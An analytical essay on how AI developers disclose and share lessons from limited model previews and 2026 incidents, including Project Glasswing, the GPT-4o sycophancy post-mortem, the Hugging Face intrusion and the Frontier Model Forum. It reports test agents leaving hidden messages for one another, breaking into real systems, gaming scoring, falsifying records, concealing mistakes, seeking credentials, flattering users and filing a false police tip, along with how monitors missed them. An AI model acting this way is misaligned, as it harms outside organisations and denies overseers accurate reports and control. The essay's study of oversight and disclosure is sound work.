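Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic wanted defenders to use it before attackers had anything similar, and called the effort Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also had access. Google was a launch partner,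 so at least one competitor that trains frontier models could use Mythos Preview from the start.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), promised a public report within 90 days, by July 6. The report would cover what the company had learned, as well as the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that it could disclose. Partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able".

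Anthropic published an initial update on May 22, halfway to the deadline. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

The update came early and, on software security, largely provided what was promised in April. It contains almost nothing about how the model behaved when partners used it or whether anyone tried to misuse it, though the phrase "what we've learned" could also have covered both.

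### Flaws in other people's software

Anthropic follows a well-defined process for handling the flaws it finds in open-source software. The model first flags a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers. The details normally become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. Until then, Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets people check later that the details haven't changed.

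By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had fixed 97, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed had doubled from 6%, but was still only 12%.

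The people who needed to know were therefore hearing about many flaws, but most had not yet acted. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic had also identified nearly 38,000 possible flaws by November, far more than anyone had checked.

Many reports may also have wasted maintainers' time. The security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but nearly two-thirds of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November went to maintainers without that review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The team behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 45 reports. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) gives the status of 34 of them: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities and nine were still being assessed. Curl's lead maintainer did credit Anthropic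 with finding a significant flaw that the project fixed in October.

Because Anthropic published a list of its findings, outsiders could check some of its figures, and they found problems. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic had not updated the list between May 22 and early September. The list then showed 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic may have been slow to update some entries.

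Much of the work did reach the public. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. VulnCheck credited Anthropic's researchers with only 442 published vulnerabilities of any severity in 2026, about 0.5% of the total. Neither figure isolates Glasswing's contribution, because Anthropic's partners would usually announce flaws in their own products themselves, and companies were also using other AI models.

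The software industry had rules for reporting flaws long before Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could follow them. But a rival AI developer learns almost nothing about the safety of its own model from a flaw in curl. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers only flaws the company finds in software, so its deadlines do not apply to faults the company finds in Claude.

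### The model's behaviour

Developers usually disclose those faults in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, the tests it went through and the problems they revealed. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. It was 244 pages long, according to *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI governance, even though Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public. Rivals could read all of it without joining Glasswing.

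System cards can also include outsiders' findings. The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company updated its account of work by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, the day after publication. The company also removed a quotation from an older model that it had attributed to Mythos Preview.

This channel's weakness is timing, because a card published on the first day of a preview covers only what the developer learned beforehand. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks by then, so the card could have included lessons from their early experience, but not from the months that followed. Anthropic could report later discoveries in the card for its next model, but a competitor running its own preview at the same time might need them sooner. By contrast, Europe's seven-day rule for reporting the worst reactions in drug trials applies while a trial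 is under way.

### Misuse attempts and partners' experience

Anthropic watched for misuse during the preview. *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's online summary of the system card, describes automatic classifiers that monitored partners' use but blocked nothing, because Anthropic trusted these partners to use the model for defence. Anthropic could therefore tell how often the classifiers raised an alarm, and could have checked how often they were wrong. Its May update included neither figure, nor any account of attempted misuse.

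Anthropic may have had few lessons to share from the preview. It had chosen organisations with strong reasons to behave well, so the preview could reveal false alarms but was a poor test of whether the filters would stop a determined criminal. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9, it launched two Mythos-class models and said it had now developed safeguards against misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). Perhaps the work was nearly finished on June 2, but other developers working on the same problem would still have wanted to know which attacks the earlier filters had missed and how Anthropic had fixed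 those gaps.

At first, partners could say little about their own findings. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they were under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said the partners had requested. Anthropic later loosened the terms to let partners talk to security teams at other companies, regulators, maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed the normal rules for disclosing flaws, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter the following week that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

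Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists published accounts of the model by the internet company Cloudflare, the security company XBOW, curl's maintainer and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as one on Firefox, so some of the partners' experience has become public. Judging by their titles, most of these accounts concern how well the model finds or exploits flaws. The new terms were also about cyber threats and security practices. It is less clear that they would let a partner tell OpenAI, for example, that Mythos Preview had ignored an instruction or hidden a mistake.

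Even with permission, a partner may hesitate to criticise a developer that can end its access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised this problem and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing their place over unflattering results, and the board could pick people who would use the model in different ways. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself.

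### Government approval for GPT-5.6

The US government helped choose early users that June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the family of models that includes Sol. OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Fortune (2026), the government had ordered Anthropic the same month to take its newest models offline after they had gone on sale.

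Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, and that it aimed for a broad release within weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The 2021 proposal had instead called for a neutral board. The government's stated concern was security, which favours choosing trusted customers over a varied group.

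The arrangement also let the government learn from the preview, alongside OpenAI and its customers. Officials wanted to test the security of new models before wider release, and a June executive order had told agencies to create a framework for companies to voluntarily offer this early access for up to 30 days. A government that tests models from several developers could notice that two of them share a fault, which neither developer could easily discover alone. But for the second developer to benefit, officials would have to be free to tell it about the fault, and to do so within weeks.

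OpenAI disliked the process and, in comments quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said it should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people defending computer networks. That is a fair description of the drawback. If the preview's lessons stay with OpenAI and the government, the public goes without these tools, and the only other developers that benefit are those the government chooses to inform.

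### The GPT-4o post-mortem

OpenAI was much more open about a fault that the public had already seen. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it too agreeable. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that these trials had not measured the right thing. People often like flattery, so a trial that asks whether they like the answers may well favour a flattering model. A larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident. Its other tests before the launch did not specifically measure flattery.

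OpenAI also identified a likely cause. It had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. It believed that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Any developer that trains on users' ratings could look for the same problem. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) drew the broader lesson that developers should test for personality faults as they would for any other safety risk.

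OpenAI gave a longer explanation only after some public pressure. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more safeguards, and the software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was delighted with the longer account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them had noticed the flattery. OpenAI could not have kept the fault quiet, and a full explanation probably helped its reputation more than silence would have. If 20 companies had noticed the flattery in a limited preview, OpenAI could have fixed it before the general release without explaining it. Users would have been better off, but other developers would not have learned that rewarding a model for users' approval can have this effect.

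### The reasons for withholding

The most convincing reason to withhold something is that criminals could use it. If Anthropic had described an unfixed flaw in software that billions of devices use, it would have put their owners at risk. This reason weakens once most people have installed the fix, and it never applied to totals. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argued that withholding details and asking for trust was a big problem. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also found something "fishy" in the data and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's hashes address only part of this criticism. They will eventually show that Anthropic had not rewritten a finding, but until the details come out, nobody can use them to tell whether the flaw is real.

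Partners' privacy is a weaker reason for keeping lessons private. A bank may not want to reveal how many security flaws Mythos Preview found in its systems, and it might not have joined without a promise of confidentiality. But Anthropic relaxed the agreements during the programme, once it wanted the information to spread. It could also publish combined findings about the model from all its partners without naming any of them.

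OpenAI's 2019 footnote gives a third reason, which is that developers may have to reveal how they built a model to discuss its faults properly. Developers seldom say this so frankly. Withholding information for this reason protects a company's commercial position and does nothing for the public. The reason is also only partly true, since OpenAI described the cause of GPT-4o's flattery in a few sentences without revealing how to build the model.

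Lessons about misuse filters are the hardest to share publicly, because attackers can read a published description of an attack as easily as defenders can, and an attack that gets past one company's filter may also work on others. OpenAI took a similar risk when it published its GPT-2 detector, but far less was at stake if someone evaded it. A developer could still publish how often its filters failed while keeping the attack method secret or sharing it only with other developers' safety teams.

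Sharing lessons from limited previews matters more now that weak filters are delaying releases. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. During such a pause, Anthropic can keep learning from its own tests and from any customers who still have restricted access. Other developers have to build filters against many of the same attacks, and they will each have to discover these weaknesses separately unless Anthropic tells them which attacks got past its filters.

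## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 and the disclosures it set off

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a distributor of AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. Within about two weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also reported that models under test had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet. The episode is close to a natural experiment on how one developer's disclosure affects others.

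No customer was using the models in these tests. The testers wanted to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so they ran them without the safeguards a commercial version would have. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A small preview limits harm by limiting the number of users, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a model that can reach them before it has any users. The lessons other developers need can therefore start to appear well before a preview.

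### From one disclosure to the next

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to find out whether its data was safe.

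On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in one of its tests. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had collected. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21.

That account prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a different Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise with a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet connection, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and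 Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. On July 29 it told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website in the same kind of exercise, and OpenAI (2026) reported this the following week. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed a similar case in early August, after The Information first reported it. PYMNTS's *Meta Model’s Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches* says Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem.

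Within two weeks of Anthropic's discovery, two of its competitors knew that the same fault had affected their own models. The news probably spread that quickly because all three companies used one supplier, which could check its records and knew which companies to contact. After the Davis-Besse incident of 1977, Babcock and Wilcox also had a warning and a list of the customers who needed it, but did not tell any of them.

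### Whether the disclosure caused the discovery

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, and the dates support this. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic and Irregular overlooked the fault for about three months. Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found all three incidents by the second day of the search.

The three incidents involved only six runs, or about 4 in every 100,000, which helps explain why nobody had come across them by accident. Someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure to look for models reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, which made it practical to search all the records.

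Still, this is one review by one developer, and Anthropic is the only source for its motives. Another developer may have searched and found nothing, or never searched, and outsiders might not hear of either. The OpenAI and Meta cases at Irregular add little, because those companies seem to have learned of them from the supplier, not from their own searches.

OpenAI's disclosure was also unusually dramatic, and a quieter one might have had no such effect. Anthropic had published a warning in April, describing a test in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped a restricted environment and reached the internet. Researchers had told the model to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), so it was easy to see the escape as a successful test. Anthropic apparently did not search its other tests for unplanned escapes until OpenAI's disclosure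 three months later. US airlines similarly failed to learn from near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

OpenAI's disclosure very probably led Anthropic to find its incidents when it did. It is much less clear that a report of a fault without a well-known victim would have prompted anyone to search their records.

### Months to notice, days to publish

Most of the delay in these cases came before anyone had noticed the failure.

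| Failure | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems | January | August | September |
| Three other Claude models did the same | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 21 |
| An Anthropic model sent the police a false tip | July 18 | More than two months later | October 9 |
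| Models from two developers went out of bounds in an AISI test | From July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |

A rule giving developers a week to publish what they found would have moved most of these dates by no more than a few weeks, while better monitoring could have saved months. AISI noticed its incident within three days because its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

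### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had noticed related problems long before July 21. It published a technical report on August 26, the same day as an outside investigation. The report was 37 pages long and the investigation was 91, according to Fortune (2026).

The OpenAI report traces the trouble to May, when agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) in separate training runs began leaving messages for one another. They were not supposed to communicate. Around May 26, an internal team saw some of these messages, as well as agents using the internet without permission.

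On June 27 a monitoring alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were again exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and shut it down, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again.

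According to the report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Dunn and Kelly's memos at Babcock and Wilcox failed in much the same way, because the people who understood the danger could not get the decision made. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The delay may also have made the models worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. Part of the research prototype's training took place while the message board was in use, and the prototype's agents later set up a new board.

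On July 6 OpenAI told the company that makes the internal service's software about a flaw its agents had found in it. OpenAI could follow the software industry's normal practice for reporting flaws, as Anthropic did with those that Mythos Preview found. But there was no settled practice for warning other AI developers about how the agents had behaved. The public first heard about the message board in early August, when OpenAI staff described it at the Black Hat security conference, as Fortune (2026) reported. That was about ten weeks after the internal team had seen it. If OpenAI had disclosed it in late May, Anthropic might have searched its tests two months earlier, though the disclosure would have been easier to ignore without a victim.

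OpenAI has since introduced automatic monitors that read agents' written reasoning and actions and send the most serious alerts to staff at any hour. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test that staff allowed to continue on June 27. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

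### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

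They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board between July 8 and July 13 to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked as the instructions demand, and agents with an impossible task were the most likely to look for a way around it. Many agents knew that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

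Other developers can use much of this. They can check their own tests for impossible tasks and look for messages between agents that should be working alone. They also have a reason to distrust their records, because the investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases they found were all small experiments.

The investigation left out some of what a competitor would most want to know. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove any confidential information except a general description of the investigators' terms. The investigators say they noted every important removal, and they note one, about how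 the company had trained and used the prototype.

The investigators also had only six days, and many of the transcripts were far too long to read in that time, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, have months and do not need an airline's permission to begin.

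METR later got better terms from Anthropic. Their agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with METR. Both investigations still depended on an invitation, and some people want to make such investigations compulsory.

### Anthropic's revised account

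In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's investigators, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The Office of Representative Casar had complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the first three incidents were the only ones, or what period and which models the 141,006 runs covered.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September Anthropic reported that the search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

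The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

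A competitor that had read only the July account would have checked its test machines for stray internet connections. That check was worth doing, but it would not have shown whether the competitor's own models might behave as recklessly as Claude had. Anthropic published quickly so that others could act, and says it should have avoided such strong claims about what its models believed. Aviation investigators handle the same problem by publishing a quick preliminary report and then a final one, so readers know which conclusions may change.

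Anthropic acted on other companies' failures as well as its own by building new tests that recreate parts of the incidents, including one based on the attack on Hugging Face. In a copy of the exercise that had gone wrong for Mythos 5, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### OpenAI's targets for disclosure

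On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had been almost dormant for a decade. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

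The rules came out on September 16, when OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had concealed mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they were not supposed to have and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, so other developers did not hear of it for about 11 months. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told Time magazine that the Hugging Face attack felt like "a big warning shot" from outside, but that there had been related incidents inside the company.

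Under the new rules, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve other organisations, take longer. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall into this group, although OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders.

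OpenAI's target of six business days is about as fast as Europe's seven-day rule for reporting the worst reactions in drug trials, and its reports are public, unlike the drug trial reports. But OpenAI can choose its deadline by deciding how much investigation a failure requires, which a drug company can't do after a death. OpenAI's targets are also voluntary, and they don't shorten the time a failure goes unnoticed.

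### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, an Anthropic model entered a false tip in an online Philadelphia police form that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it "may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7 and planned to publish a report on this and other unintended behaviour two days later. By then, the police had had the tip for 81 days. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) emphasised how long the company took to inform the police.

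Anthropic did not know about the tip for much of that time. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that the company took more than two months to discover the tip, and that the tip did not seem to have diverted police resources. If the discovery took that long, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out. That is still slow compared with July, when it took three days after finding the incidents to notify the organisations its models had attacked.

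Anthropic began its July review five days after the model sent the tip, but it was checking cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had broken into something, which lying on a public form does not involve. Another company's disclosure can prompt a developer to look for the same kind of failure but may do little to reveal a different kind.

### Whether publication prevents repetition

AISI started its test on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had given the models internet access to make conditions closer to a real attacker's. It told them which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the rest of the internet. AISI recorded 19 events in which models went out of bounds. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions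 in AISI's testing.

OpenAI's warning was already public but did not prevent this failure. However, four days is very little time to redesign a test, and OpenAI had not yet published its detailed findings. The case also shows the advantage of a tester that works with several developers, because AISI could see two rivals' models fail in the same exercise.

The training mistake that OpenAI disclosed in May could provide another test. The company had accidentally let models' written reasoning affect their rewards, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. According to *AI News*, the mistake affected some models that OpenAI had already released, but the company found no clear signs that they had become harder to monitor. A developer reading this could reasonably have given the problem low priority, though it matters more now because OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on written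 reasoning.

When another developer reports the same mistake, the date of its training run matters more than the date of its report. OpenAI's public warning could not have helped a developer whose run took place before May, but a later run would show that the warning did not prevent a repeat.

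## The Frontier Model Forum: confidential exchange among competitors

Before their models broke out of tests in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could already warn one another privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023. Its other members are Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But it was OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face intrusion that led Anthropic to search its records, and a shared supplier that told OpenAI its model had attacked a real website. If anyone had passed a warning through the Forum by then, it had no visible effect.

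### What members agreed to share

The Forum's founders wanted it to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks, but members took 20 months to sign an agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Meanwhile, the Forum tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

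The agreement of March 2025 covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

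Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, responding to incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, internal guidance, monitoring, and checking a company's own systems for weaknesses. A member could use a rival's finding to write a new test or to create training data that closes a safety gap, but it should not use the finding to make a better product. This restriction partly addresses OpenAI's concern in 2019 about revealing proprietary systems. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it gives few details.

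### A jailbreak and a flattering model

Suppose a customer in a limited preview finds a series of prompts that gets past a model's cybersecurity filters. The developer can send the prompts to the Forum's other members, who can try them on their own models and strengthen their filters if the prompts work. Secrecy helps because criminals could use the prompts too.

Recipients also need to know how urgent the problem is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a public method for scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores, and is taking comments until December 21, 2026.

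Suppose the preview reveals that rewarding a model for users' approval has made it flatter them, as happened with GPT-4o. A developer could tell its rivals about the flattery, but perhaps without the protections of the Forum's agreement, which the Forum describes as narrowly limited to risks to national security and public safety. Nobody has attacked the model, and flattery isn't a dangerous capability in the Forum's sense. On a generous reading, it could count as a flaw that compromises "intended functionality", but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are all attacks or ways to get round safeguards.

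The categories also leave out trouble-free previews, although developers need those to estimate how rare a hazard is.

### The first year

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, says members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May it said the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

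Outsiders cannot check how members use the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page links to three documents about the agreement, but none gives the number of findings exchanged, describes a case or lists changes that members made. No title in the Forum's *Publications* list suggests such an account either. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that the details of how members implemented and used the agreement were unclear.

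Some secrecy is justified, but the Forum could publish the number of reports its members share without revealing any jailbreak. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, keeps its members' reports confidential but has published how many it receives. Without a rough count, nobody outside the Forum can estimate how much its agreement adds to the pass-through.

Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports one publicly known use of the channel. OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information through the Forum about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model, and American companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing this without permission. The members have a commercial reason to cooperate on this, because they all stand to lose customers to cheap imitations. Their cooperation doesn't show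 that a member would tell its rivals about an embarrassing fault in its own model.

The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first, and to set up further channels with governments where needed. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. As of August 2026, its members still did not include SpaceXAI or any start-up. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in June that governments should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. He may be right, though he runs one of the existing channels. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

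### Keeping near misses out of mandatory reports

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that lawmakers should not confuse information sharing with incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives information, while reporting is a formal notice to an authority about a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum expects companies to share less with rivals if telling them about a fault could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator.

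The Forum also warned that a broad definition of an incident would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones. It therefore wants mandatory reports to cover precisely defined events and thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. Deadlines should allow for a company not yet knowing the cause.

Experience elsewhere supports part of this. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because NASA can't punish them, and Anthropic had to correct the explanation it published so quickly in July 2026. But INPO's members also accept its rule that plants must report mistakes and minor failures to it. An industry can therefore keep near misses from the regulator and still require companies to report them to an industry body.

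Under the Forum's agreement, each developer decides what to share. It loses little by sharing a jailbreak that an outsider discovered, but may look careless if it admits that its own training taught a model to deceive. Other members could therefore receive only the least embarrassing findings, and nobody outside the company would know what was missing. GovAI, a research organisation, wants developers to report near misses as well as incidents. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that current arrangements do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry.

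The public is also outside the exchange. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand the risks.

### What the nuclear operators added

Both INPO and the Forum are private exchanges that companies set up themselves, but INPO can make much stronger demands of its members.

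| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sending in findings | Compulsory, with deadlines | Voluntary |
| Inspection | A team visits each plant about every two years | None announced |
| Duty to answer | Members must act on the most important recommendations, and INPO checks | None announced; members agree only to limits on use |
| Sanctions | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance, suspension | None announced |
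| Shared fate | Owners help pay for a serious accident at another plant | No common fund for damages |

A member can learn of a failure through the Forum's channel, but nothing the Forum has announced ensures that the member checks its own model for the same failure.

A disaster at one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them. But unlike most of the utilities that founded INPO, AI developers compete for the same customers. When the government made Anthropic take its newest models offline in June 2026, its customers could switch to another developer.

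### What competitors may lawfully discuss

American antitrust law bars competitors from fixing prices or dividing up a market, but not from warning each other about a jailbreak. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) says some sharing about AI security is presumably legal already. But legality often depends on the facts of each case, so company lawyers can't give researchers general permission to call their counterparts, and an official opinion often takes months. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, without replacing them.

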